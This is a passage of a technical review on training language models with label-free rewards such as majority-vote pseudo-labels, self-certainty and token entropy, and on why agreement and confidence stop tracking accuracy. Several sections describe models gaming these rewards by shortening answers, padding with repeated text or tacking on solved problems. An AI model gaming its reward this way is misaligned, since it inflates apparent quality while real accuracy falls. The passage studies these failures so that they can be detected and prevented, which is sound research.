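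The degraded questions matter for accuracy estimation because agreement rose on them while accuracy fell. An observer without labels would see only the rise in agreement. On questions the Llama model ended up getting wrong, the right answer won the vote at about 58% of the early steps but almost never in the last third of training. When majority answers were still changing often, 41.1% of the sampled answers were right, compared with only 3.3% once the majority answers had settled.

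Unlike in the worked example, many majority answers that were right before training were wrong afterward. With 64 votes, sampling noise should rarely overturn a clear majority, so interference between questions is a more likely cause in those cases. Lin and colleagues also suspect that training on hard questions worsens the answers to easier ones.

### What remains unmeasured

These experiments show that majority-vote training can make the level of agreement a very poor estimate of accuracy. They provide less evidence about whether answers with higher agreement are still more likely to be correct. The studies track average agreement and accuracy over time, but they do not report the ECE of agreement, or its AUROC before and after training. Researchers could calculate both from the rollouts they already sample, given the true answers.

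Some indirect evidence suggests that agreement measured before training is useful for ranking questions. Shafayat and colleagues selected the easiest third of DAPO twice, once by the original model's true success rate and once by the vote share of its majority answer. Training on either selection prevented the collapse for three passes, and accuracy reached about the same level as with correctness rewards on all of DAPO. The vote share therefore identified suitable questions without labels.

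Once training on a small set has made the sampled answers unanimous on nearly all questions, the AUROC of agreement must be close to 0.5, as in the worked example. Before that point, it would rise if right answers became unanimous sooner than wrong ones, and fall if many questions degraded in the way Lin and colleagues describe.

### Better ways of counting votes

Several newer methods try to make the pseudo-labels more accurate. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to solutions whose steps the model generates with high confidence. CoRE (Mehrish and Vascon) connects solutions that have the same answer, and makes a connection stronger if their reasoning is similar and the model generated both with high confidence. It then looks for the most strongly connected group of solutions and uses that group's answer as the pseudo-label.

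This allows a minority answer to win. Suppose 8 rollouts give the right answer and 24 give the same wrong one. Without the confidence weights, the right group wins only if its internal connections are more than (24 − 1)/(8 − 1), or about 3.3, times as strong as the wrong group's. If the right rollouts are more confident, the required ratio is lower. With the difference in confidence that Mehrish and Vascon measured, it falls to slightly below 1. If the model is more confident in its wrong solutions, the weights favor the wrong group.

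CoRE improved accuracy over the untrained models by an average of 21.7 points, and majority voting improved it by 20.4. CoRE's largest advantage over majority voting was 7.5 points, on GPQA. In three comparisons, CoRE reached majority voting's final accuracy in 54% to 70% fewer steps.

More accurate pseudo-labels would leave fewer questions on which the model becomes unanimous about a wrong answer. They would not by themselves keep agreement informative, because CoRE still rewards rollouts for giving the same answer as the others. Mehrish and Vascon note that CoRE becomes equivalent to majority voting when the rollouts are nearly unanimous, since there is no minority left to recover. The additional information in the graph is therefore least useful after training that makes agreement uninformative. *MS-TTRL* (2026) observes that most variants of TTRL still depend on how often the model gives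 each answer.

### Falling label accuracy in self-play

In self-play, a model also writes its own questions. *R-Zero* (2025) trains two copies of a language model, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger earns rewards for writing problems on which the Solver's answers are about evenly divided. The Solver then trains on these problems, with its majority answers as pseudo-labels. This improved Qwen3-4B-Base by 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks.

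Meanwhile, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, judged against a stronger model's answers, according to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*. The Challenger's problems also became harder, so the decline does not prove that training made the votes worse on a given problem. Even so, the Challenger is meant to produce problems with an agreement of about 0.5 in every round. If it did, agreement stayed about the same while accuracy fell, and a conversion from agreement to accuracy fitted in the first round would have given estimates 16 percentage points too high in the third.

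*AERO* (2026) reports a larger decline for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose majority answers were right only 35% of the time by the last of five rounds. It also attributes the decline to harder questions. Separating the two causes would require repeating the vote on a fixed set of questions in every round.

*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) follows a pool of unlabeled questions through three rounds of training on pseudo-labels. The share of questions with identical answers across repeated attempts rose in each round, and so did the accuracy of the pseudo-labels. The method uses some labeled questions and trains only on selected pseudo-labels, which may have kept the model from reinforcing its own wrong answers.

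## Training language models on their own token-level confidence

Majority voting requires a program to extract and compare final answers. A reward based on token probabilities can score each rollout separately, so it also works for code or free-form text. The main methods of this kind appeared in May and June 2025. They raised accuracy quickly, but with longer training, accuracy often fell while confidence kept rising.

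### The rewards and how to raise them without a better answer

Suppose a rollout consists of the tokens y_1 to y_T, and at position t the model gives each token v in a vocabulary of V tokens the probability p_t(v). Four rewards have received the most attention:

- **Self-certainty:** −(1/(T·V)) Σ_t Σ_v log(V·p_t(v)). Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use it in a method called Intuitor.
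- **Negative token entropy:** (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v). This is the reward in RENT, by Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, and in one version of EM-RL, by Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*.
- **Sequence log-probability:** Σ_t log p_t(y_t). This is the reward in another version of EM-RL. Later comparisons usually divide it by T.
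- **Sequence probability:** Π_t p_t(y_t). Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, use it in a method called RLSC.

A model can raise each reward without changing its answer. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the model reaches a wrong answer in 20 tokens. It gives 15 easy tokens a probability of 0.99 each and five hard tokens a probability of 0.6 each, and splits the remaining probability equally among the other three tokens each time. The model could leave out half of its reasoning, keeping seven easy and three hard tokens, or it could repeat a sentence it has already written, adding 20 easy tokens.

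| Reward | Original, 20 tokens | Shortened, 10 tokens | Padded, 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.067 | 0.201 | 0.055 |
| Sequence log-probability | −2.70 | −1.60 | −2.91 |
| Log-probability per token | −0.135 | −0.160 | −0.073 |
| Negative token entropy | −0.33 | −0.38 | −0.20 |
| Self-certainty | 2.23 | 2.10 | 2.56 |

Shortening the answer triples the sequence probability, because each additional token multiplies it by a number below 1. The last three rewards are averages over tokens, so they rise when the model adds tokens it can predict with high confidence. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which self-certainty favored long answers less than entropy did, but padding still raises self-certainty here.

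None of these quantities estimates accuracy by itself. Sequence probability is the probability of one exact wording, which is tiny for a long solution even if every likely wording leads to the same answer. Self-certainty has no upper limit. If the model raises an easy token's probability from 0.99 to 0.999, self-certainty at that position rises from 2.9 to 4.6. Estimating accuracy from such a signal therefore requires fitting a threshold or a conversion on labeled data, as with ATC, and refitting it as training raises the signal.

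### Five rewards compared on one model

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with majority voting and four token-level rewards, and tuned the settings for each reward separately. They found three patterns of failure:

- **Slow decline:** With self-certainty and majority voting, accuracy declined gradually, and the model did not collapse within one pass over the data.
- **Shortening:** With sequence probability, the model became more confident but its answers became far too short.
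- **Repetition:** With token entropy and log-probability per token, the model filled its answers with repeated text, which lowered entropy.

The second and third patterns match the example. He et al. suggest that dividing the log-probability by answer length would probably reduce the shortening, but their results with log-probability per token suggest that this replaces one problem with another. Zhao et al. observed both problems. When they rewarded total log-probability, Qwen2.5-3B's answers got shorter and its accuracy fell sharply. When they divided by length and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, the answers became too long and training destabilized. After only a few updates with token entropy as the reward, the same small model responded to every question with one repeated character, which made it almost perfectly confident and always wrong.

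A user without labels could notice one-line answers or endless repetition by reading a few outputs. A slow decline is harder to detect because the text can still look normal. Length alone is also ambiguous, since Intuitor made Qwen2.5-3B's answers longer while its accuracy improved.

### What happens on a single problem

To see whether this kind of training corrects errors, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random MATH-500 problems. The reward was log-probability per token, and each run lasted 100 epochs with eight rollouts per update. They tracked the greedy answer, which the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

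Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct on only three of the 25 problems. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model only became more confident in the answer it already gave, right or wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct. That rollout was usually correct on the two problems that improved, but alternated between right and wrong on the problem that got worse.

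Confidence therefore rose on nearly every problem, whether or not the model was right. An accuracy estimate based on confidence would have risen much more than accuracy did on these 25 problems.

As with majority voting, training on wrong answers could still help on other problems. He et al. chose six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong and trained on each one alone. In every case, the model learned to solve two other problems that it had got wrong before training.

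### The evidence in favor

Token-level rewards can substantially improve accuracy in very few steps. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLSC for 10 or 20 steps, and its accuracy rose by 21.2 percentage points on MATH-500 and by 13.4 points on AIME 2024. Agarwal and colleagues also report substantial gains from entropy minimization in mathematics, physics and coding. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) found meaningful improvements after ten steps, although lowering entropy too far could harm reasoning.

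Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. Intuitor raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.4% to 61.2%, nearly as high as the 63.6% reached with correctness rewards. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks not used in training, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while correctness rewards lowered it to 8.5%. Intuitor also worked on larger Qwen models and on Llama and OLMo models.

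Prabhudesai and colleagues tested RENT on six models and five benchmarks, and accuracy rose in all 30 combinations. They usually trained on the test questions, without the answers, but for the grade-school problems in GSM8K they used separate training questions.

Part of such a gain could come from writing the final answer in the required format, so they also trained models with a reward for correct formatting alone. RENT beat this control in 25 of the 30 combinations. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in percent.

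| Benchmark | Before training | Format reward only | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.6 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| MATH-500 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 82.3 |
| AMC | 42.3 | 45.8 | 51.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.0 | 15.6 | 27.0 |
| GPQA | 31.1 | 33.8 | 36.5 |

Prabhudesai and colleagues also plotted accuracy and confidence during two training runs, one on AMC and one on MATH-500. Confidence rose with accuracy in both runs. The researchers take this as evidence that confidence correlates with accuracy, and conclude that the model is well calibrated overall even if it is overconfident on some answers.

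### Why two rising curves are not enough

The plot compares average confidence and average accuracy at different points in training. These averages don't show whether right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones at the same point, which is necessary for using confidence as an accuracy signal. Confidence is also the reward in these runs, so it would rise during any successful optimization. If accuracy rises for another reason, such as fewer unfinished answers, the two curves will still be strongly correlated.

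Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 60% during training, while mean confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.95. Three very different models could produce these final averages:

| Final confidence in right answers | Final confidence in wrong answers | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0 |

The curves would look the same in all three cases, although confidence would rank the answers perfectly in the first, not at all in the second and in reverse in the third. The curves also do not show that confidence is calibrated, since in this example mean confidence exceeds accuracy by 20 points at the start and 35 at the end.

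A better test would measure the signal's AUROC before and after training, using answers sampled from the model on the same labeled questions with the same settings. For a signal on a probability scale, it would also measure the ECE. A model trained with correctness rewards would serve as the comparison.

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared confidence with correctness directly, but only before training. The correlation between the two was much higher for the last part of the response than for the first, but it was low for the tokens of the final answer itself. One possible reason is that the model has usually stated its result by then and can copy it with high confidence even if it is wrong.

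Zhao and colleagues came closest to running the missing test. They compared the self-certainty of right and wrong answers on MATH-500 after training, using a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another. The test statistic divided by the number of right–wrong pairs is the AUROC, so this is direct evidence about ranking. Self-certainty separated right from wrong answers more strongly after training with Intuitor than after training with correctness rewards, even though Intuitor also raised self-certainty overall.

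This is the best evidence that a token-level signal can remain useful after a model is trained to maximize it. However, the model was still performing well, and the results are p-values and effect sizes rather than AUROC. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Prabhudesai and colleagues report an AUROC or ECE before and after training, and neither do the two later studies discussed below. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* also leaves the effect on calibration to future work.

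### Early gains and later decline

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed several models through 80 steps of training on the MATH dataset, with self-certainty, token entropy and log-probability per token as rewards. The table gives the percent accuracy on MATH-500 for some of the runs.

| Model | Reward | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
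| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Token entropy | 52.4 | 54.0 | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Self-certainty | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Token entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

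Most runs improved at first and then declined, some to below their starting accuracy. But the mathematics model was still improving at step 80, and Qwen3-1.7B stayed well above its starting accuracy with the token-entropy reward. The instruction-tuned model declined from the beginning. Zhang and colleagues report that all three rewards steadily lowered the entropy of the model's outputs, so one cannot tell from a steady rise in confidence whether accuracy is rising or falling.

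For Qwen2.5-3B, they also counted right answers regardless of format. In the first 20 steps, the number of right answers in the correct format rose from 260 to 288, but the total number of right answers fell from 291 to 289. The early gain in measured accuracy therefore came almost entirely from formatting. Confidence and measured accuracy can rise together even if the model does not solve any more problems. The format control in the RENT experiments suggests that formatting does not explain the gains in every model.

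By step 40, the total had fallen to 261. (The text of *No Free Lunch* gives 235, but the detailed counts and the reported accuracy show that this is the number of wrong answers.)

Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to a change from underconfidence to overconfidence. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B sometimes found the right answer after about 2,800 tokens, then kept checking it until it reached the length limit. After 40 steps with token entropy as the reward, it solved the same problems concisely. After 80 steps, it made an arithmetic error on one of them and gave the wrong result without checking. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a correction, also became less frequent during training with self-certainty.

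This explanation fits the examples, but "overconfidence" here means stopping too early. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how far the model's confidence exceeded its accuracy.

They also found that models with higher initial entropy gained more. They tested this by averaging the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. The mixtures with an initial entropy of about 0.49 or more improved, while those at 0.44 or less barely did. Further entropy minimization may therefore help little when a model's entropy is already low, although low entropy does not indicate how accurate the model is.

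### Self-certainty rising while accuracy falls to zero

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme failure in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor on the MATH dataset. Between steps 30 and 80, mean self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while accuracy on the MATH test questions fell from 73.4% to zero. In a run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy also fell to zero while self-certainty rose.

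One of the final model's answers shows how this can happen. When asked for a sum involving the proper divisors of 284, the model calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 out of its list. It checked the incomplete list repeatedly and reached the wrong answer. This response had an average self-certainty of 101.6, while a correct response from an earlier version of the model had 93.7. Repeated checking adds easily predicted tokens, which raise the average whether or not the model finds the error.

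The fall to zero may overstate the loss of reasoning ability. The wrong response was 3,641 tokens long, but the limit in the accuracy test was 3,072, so some answers may have been cut off. Even if they were, self-certainty failed as an accuracy signal in this first run, because an unfinished answer is also wrong. Accuracy did not fall to zero in every run. In another comparison by Lu and colleagues, Intuitor peaked at 69.7% and ended at 62.7%.

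Lu and colleagues also use a simplified model to explain why accuracy can rise before it falls. The first token determines both whether the answer is right and how certain the model will be about the remaining tokens. It has three options: a wrong answer with low certainty, the right answer with medium certainty, and a wrong answer with high certainty. Training with self-certainty as the reward shifts probability toward the more certain options. The AUROC values in the table follow from the probabilities, because the right answer always ranks above the first wrong answer and below the second.

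| Stage of training | Wrong, low certainty | Right, medium certainty | Wrong, high certainty | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.99 |
| Highest accuracy | 24% | 52% | 24% | 0.50 |
| Later | 0.3% | 11% | 88% | 0.004 |

At the start of training, self-certainty is an excellent signal of correctness because nearly all wrong answers have low certainty. Training on it removes those answers first, which raises accuracy. Of the wrong answers that remain, a growing share have higher self-certainty than the right answer. When accuracy peaks, self-certainty no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. After that, mean self-certainty keeps rising while accuracy falls to zero.

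The example is artificial, and the certainty of each option stays fixed. In a real network, training can also change how certain the model is about right and wrong answers, as the ranking result for Intuitor suggests. But the example shows that a signal that selects answers very well before training can become useless through training, even if no answer's relative certainty changes.

### Does using the current model prevent reward hacking?

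Zhao and colleagues compared calculating self-certainty with the model being trained and with a frozen copy of the original. With the frozen copy, the model learned after about 100 updates to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised the reward, but answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the reward was calculated with the model being trained. They conclude that this prevents reward hacking because the reward changes along with the model.

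Other results in the same work limit this conclusion. When Zhao and colleagues first applied Intuitor to Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, training collapsed almost immediately, even though the current model calculated the reward. The 7B model tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and training reinforced this behavior. They restored stability with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more rollouts per question. In another experiment, they maximized the current model's self-certainty directly by gradient descent, without comparing rollouts. Accuracy rose briefly before the model collapsed.

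Later studies used the current model and still found a decline. The results conflict most directly for Qwen2.5-3B. Zhao and colleagues trained it with Intuitor for two passes over the MATH dataset, and its accuracy stayed near its peak. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with similar settings, and its accuracy fell from 58.3% to 45.4% within about one and a half passes. The reason for the difference is unclear.

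Lu and colleagues tried several changes to Intuitor on Qwen3-1.7B. Randomly discarding 10%, 20% or 40% of the rollouts slowed the decline, but final accuracy was still 0%, 3.1% and 15.1%, respectively. In another run, they gave a reward of 1 to the two rollouts with the highest self-certainty for each question and 0 to the rest. Accuracy peaked at 75.9% and ended at 6.1%. Each variant was run only once, but the results suggest that the decline comes more from which rollouts self-certainty favors than from the exact size of the reward.

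Using the current model therefore seems to remove one way of exploiting the reward in some settings, but it does not keep self-certainty connected to accuracy. Part of the problem may be that Intuitor divides the differences in self-certainty between rollouts by their standard deviation, so even very small differences can produce large updates, whether or not they are related to correctness. Majority-vote rewards become equal once all rollouts agree, but self-certainty almost always differs slightly between rollouts.

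### Rewarding only consistent differences

Selective internal feedback (SIF), the method Lu and colleagues propose, tries to ignore such unreliable differences. It still rewards self-certainty, but replaces the simple average with a series of comparisons:

1. Sort the tokens of each rollout by self-certainty and calculate the average in ten windows of 100 tokens, from the most certain tokens to the least certain.
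2. Compare every pair of rollouts for the same question. A rollout wins if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
3. Give a reward of 1 to rollouts that beat at least three-quarters of the others, and 0 to the rest.
4. Skip questions on which all rollouts receive the same reward, and exclude rollouts shorter than 550 tokens.

A rollout can't earn a reward just because a few of its tokens are extremely certain. The length limit also prevents the model from earning a reward with very short answers. An experiment by Lu and colleagues motivated this design. They rewarded only one part of the sorted list at a time. Rewarding the most certain 10% of tokens raised accuracy quickly but then led to a large decline, while rewarding the least certain 10% preserved more of the early gain.

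In a comparison with Intuitor, SIF's accuracy peaked at 73.4% and ended at 72.7%. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SIF's final average accuracy over 12 benchmarks was 39.2%, compared with 34.5% for the best version of Intuitor and 24.0% before training. These runs made one pass over the MATH dataset, so they do not show whether SIF would also decline later.

The rollouts that SIF kept for training were more accurate than the full set throughout, but the gap shrank by about half, from 4.7 percentage points early in training to 2.4 in the middle and 2.2 at the end. This is only indirect evidence of how well self-certainty ranks answers, because SIF also selects by length and skips some questions. Still, it suggests that using self-certainty more carefully can preserve a model's accuracy even as the signal becomes less informative.

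## A comparison case: confidence after training on correct answers

Reinforcement learning with correctness rewards also makes language models more confident, so models trained this way can help show how much of the damage to accuracy signals comes from rewarding the signals themselves. (The problem is not new. For the loss of calibration, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, a model whose later training used human preferences.)

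### Why a right-or-wrong reward sharpens answers

Suppose a model has to judge whether its own answer is correct, and answers of this kind are right 60% of the time. It outputs "Yes" with probability q, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the judgment is correct and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q. This rises from 0.52 at the calibrated value, q = 0.6, to a maximum of 0.60 at q = 1, where the model is certain.

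Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict given labels, does not have this property. It maximizes the average log-probability of the correct label. If one of two answers is correct 60% of the time and the model gives it probability q, that average is 0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q), which is largest at q = 0.6.

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to judge its own answers in both ways, with the same data and 1,600 steps each time. They then sorted its answers to TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, into ten equal groups by confidence. The table shows four of the groups.

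| Group | Fine-tuning: accuracy | Fine-tuning: confidence | Correctness reward: accuracy | Correctness reward: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 0.23 | 17% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.46 | 44% | 0.01 |
| 6 | 64% | 0.64 | 67% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 91% | 0.86 | 89% | 1.00 |

After training with correctness rewards, confidence jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as accuracy passes 50%, which matches the calculation. Confidence doesn't match accuracy in most groups, but it still ranks the groups correctly by accuracy.

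When a model answers questions instead of judging answers, its expected reward is the total probability it assigns to correct rollouts. Ma and colleagues claim that the optimum must put all the probability on a single correct rollout. They prove only that this is one optimum, since spreading the probability over several correct rollouts gives the same expected reward. In both cases the model assigns no probability to wrong answers, so certainty is justified on any question it has learned to solve.

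The model becomes overconfident on the other questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that its certainty carries over from the training questions to similar new ones, even when its correctness does not. The reward does not discourage this because, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out, confident and hesitant errors both earn 0.

The training algorithm may add to the overconfidence. Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained models to predict the probability of random yes-or-no outcomes, including the results of biological experiments. GRPO made the predictions overconfident, while two other algorithms produced well-calibrated ones. Removing the division by the standard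 deviation eliminated the overconfidence.

### Level and ranking before and after training

Three studies report both ECE and AUROC. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and, separately, on code. On mathematics, they measured confidence from token probabilities and also by asking the model to state it as a number. Xie and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on the seven tasks they had trained it on, and measured confidence as the probability of its chosen label or of "Yes".

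Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Two-thirds of the questions lacked at least one of the two paragraphs needed to answer them. They tested stated confidence on HotpotQA and on six benchmarks not used in training. The trained models served as baselines for RLCR, their method that also rewards calibrated confidence.

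| Model and signal | Test questions | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, token probabilities | Mathematics | 49.0 → 60.4 | 0.31 → 0.26 | 0.78 → 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B, stated confidence | Mathematics | 46.4 → 57.4 | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.61 → 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, signal not specified | Code | 44.2 → 51.4 | 0.34 → 0.29 | 0.70 → 0.77 |
| Qwen3-4B, label or "Yes" probability | Seven training tasks | 78.2 → 80.6 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
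| Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence | HotpotQA | 39.7 → 63.0 | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence | Six new benchmarks | 53.3 → 53.9 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |

(The figures for Qwen3-8B are averages over its individual benchmarks. On mathematics, two of them differ slightly from the averages that Ma and colleagues print.)

ECE fell in five of the six rows, and accuracy rose in all five. When an overconfident model gets more answers right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrinks, even if its confidence is no more sensible than before. On the six new benchmarks, accuracy barely changed, so this effect was absent, and ECE rose. That row is the clearest evidence that training with correctness rewards can itself make the level of confidence less accurate.

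Ma and colleagues tried to remove the effect of rising accuracy by counting only the groups of predictions whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. In their run on mathematics, this measure of overconfidence rose even though ECE fell. By their definition it cannot exceed ECE, but after training it did on all five benchmarks, so they probably averaged over only the overconfident predictions. The predictions that were still overconfident after training had become more so.

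The training curves for AIME 2024 show mean confidence ending above 0.98 and its variance falling from 0.006 to about 0.001. These curves must come from a different measurement than the table, which gives a final accuracy of 42.5% and an ECE of 0.370, so mean confidence there could be at most about 0.80 (0.425 + 0.370).

The ranking of answers by confidence changed less consistently. For token probabilities, AUROC fell on four of the five mathematics benchmarks, but only by 0.03 on average, and the ranking improved on code. Stated confidence had carried little information about correctness, and training removed most of it. After training, the Qwen2.5-7B model gave nearly all its HotpotQA answers a confidence between 0.9 and 1, which makes them hard to rank. On CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy was about 90%, similarly high confidence made the model look well calibrated by coincidence.

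Damani and colleagues also measured the average probability of the tokens in the answer after training. On HotpotQA, this signal had an AUROC of 0.72, so it still ranked the model's answers fairly well even though stated confidence had become useless. Its ECE was 0.36, about as bad as that of stated confidence. Answer probability did not rank answers well for a model they trained on mathematics, where its AUROC was 0.52.

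These experiments left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so that step cannot be the only cause of overconfidence. But the base and trained models received different prompts for stating their confidence, which may account for part of the change. The effect was also weaker in other models. On the new benchmarks, ECE stayed at 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and rose from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B, whose AUROC improved slightly.

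This may be because these models had already been through later stages of training. Xie and colleagues also started from a model whose training had ended with reinforcement learning. They conclude that correctness rewards made confidence less reliable, but their figures support this only in comparison with supervised fine-tuning, which reached an AUROC of 0.88 and an ECE of 0.03. Compared with the starting model, correctness rewards left the ranking unchanged and slightly improved the level. The earlier reinforcement learning may already have done much of the damage.

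Some developers publish a model's versions from every training stage, which avoids this difficulty. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared such versions and found that the probabilities became sharper at each stage, from fine-tuning through preference training to correctness rewards.

### A narrower gap between right and wrong answers

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's confidence in its right and wrong answers, measured as the average log-probability per token of each answer. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with GRPO on the DAPO problems. Before training, right answers generally scored higher than wrong ones. Training raised both scores but narrowed the gap. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model had become more overconfident and that its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones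 less well.

The narrower gap is clear evidence about the level of confidence but only weak evidence about how well confidence ranks answers. A log-probability cannot exceed 0, so the gap between right and wrong answers has to shrink as both groups approach that limit. Suppose right answers average −0.20 and wrong ones −0.40, and each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.20. The AUROC is then 0.76. If training divides every value by four, the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05, but the order of the answers does not change, so the AUROC is still 0.76. A threshold fitted before training, such as −0.30, would no longer work, because nearly every answer would be above it.

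Jin and colleagues also varied how much training rewarded entropy. A small bonus for high entropy reduced both the rise in confidence and the narrowing of the gap, and a small penalty increased both. In another run, they adjusted the bonus automatically to keep entropy near its value before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, and ended higher than without the bonus. Rising confidence is therefore a side effect of correctness rewards that can largely be prevented without giving up accuracy. Preventing it would work against the objective if confidence were itself the reward.

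### What each reward does to a wrong answer

The two kinds of reward differ most on questions the model usually gets wrong. Suppose five of eight rollouts give the wrong answer 12, two give the right answer 15 and one gives the wrong answer 9. The table shows the value GRPO assigns to each rollout. Training makes rollouts with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

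| Answer | Rollouts | Correctness reward | Majority-vote reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 5 | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| 15 (right) | 2 | +1.73 | −1.29 |
| 9 (wrong) | 1 | −0.58 | −1.29 |

The correctness reward lowers the probability of 12, while the majority-vote reward raises it and makes the right answer less likely. A reward for token-level confidence would also raise the probability of 12 if that confidence was higher in the rollouts that answered 12 than in the others.

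In the earlier example with three kinds of question, the formula for a full update gives an agreement of 0.97 but an accuracy of only 0.70 after three updates with majority-vote rewards. If the reward goes to the right answer instead, both reach 0.96 after three updates. The model becomes almost as certain, but agreement now estimates accuracy without error because the right answer has become the most frequent one on every question.

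This correction works only if the model samples a right answer. If the right answer has a probability of 1%, all eight rollouts are wrong 92% of the time. They then all receive a reward of 0, so GRPO makes no update for that question. Updates for other questions can still raise the model's confidence in its wrong answer. Overconfidence under correctness rewards should therefore be worst on hard questions. After training, the ECE of Qwen3-8B was indeed higher on AIME 2025 (0.47) than on MATH-500 (0.05).

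*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested the role of wrong rewards directly. It compared GRPO training on true labels, on majority answers used as pseudo-labels, and on only the correct pseudo-labels. When training used all the pseudo-labels, the model's accuracy rose at first and then fell rapidly, after the pseudo-labels had steadily become less accurate. Removing the wrong pseudo-labels kept the model stable.

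The collapse seems to come mainly from rewarding wrong answers, not from sharpening itself. This fits Shafayat and colleagues' runs on the DAPO problems, where only majority-vote training collapsed. Moderate overconfidence, however, occurs under both kinds of reward.

### A test that would isolate the effect

To isolate the effect of the objective, one would need two runs that differ only in the reward:

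- **Same starting point:** both runs use the same base model, ideally one without earlier reinforcement learning, and the same questions, algorithm and number of rollouts.
- **Same signal:** confidence or agreement is calculated in the same way for both models, with the same prompt and sampling temperature.
- **Both properties:** the test reports ECE and AUROC on the training questions and on new ones.
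- **Matched accuracy:** the test compares versions of the two models that are equally accurate.

Without the last condition, a model could look better calibrated just because it is more accurate. If two models always report a confidence of 0.95 and their accuracies are 60% and 70%, their ECEs are 0.35 and 0.25, although neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC also depends on which errors remain. A model that stops making its least confident errors becomes more accurate, but its AUROC can fall because those errors were the easiest to recognize.

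Accuracy under intrinsic rewards often rises and then falls, so a run may reach the same accuracy twice. Comparing both points with the correctness run at the same accuracy would show whether the signal is already a worse estimate of accuracy while the model is improving, or only during the decline.

No existing study meets all these conditions. A study by He and colleagues compared majority-vote and correctness rewards on the same model and problems but did not report ECE or AUROC.

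Zhao and colleagues made the nearest comparison. They found that self-certainty separated right from wrong answers more strongly after training on self-certainty than after training with correctness rewards. The two models had the same starting point, data and settings, and their accuracies on MATH-500 were close enough that the larger effect size also means a higher AUROC.

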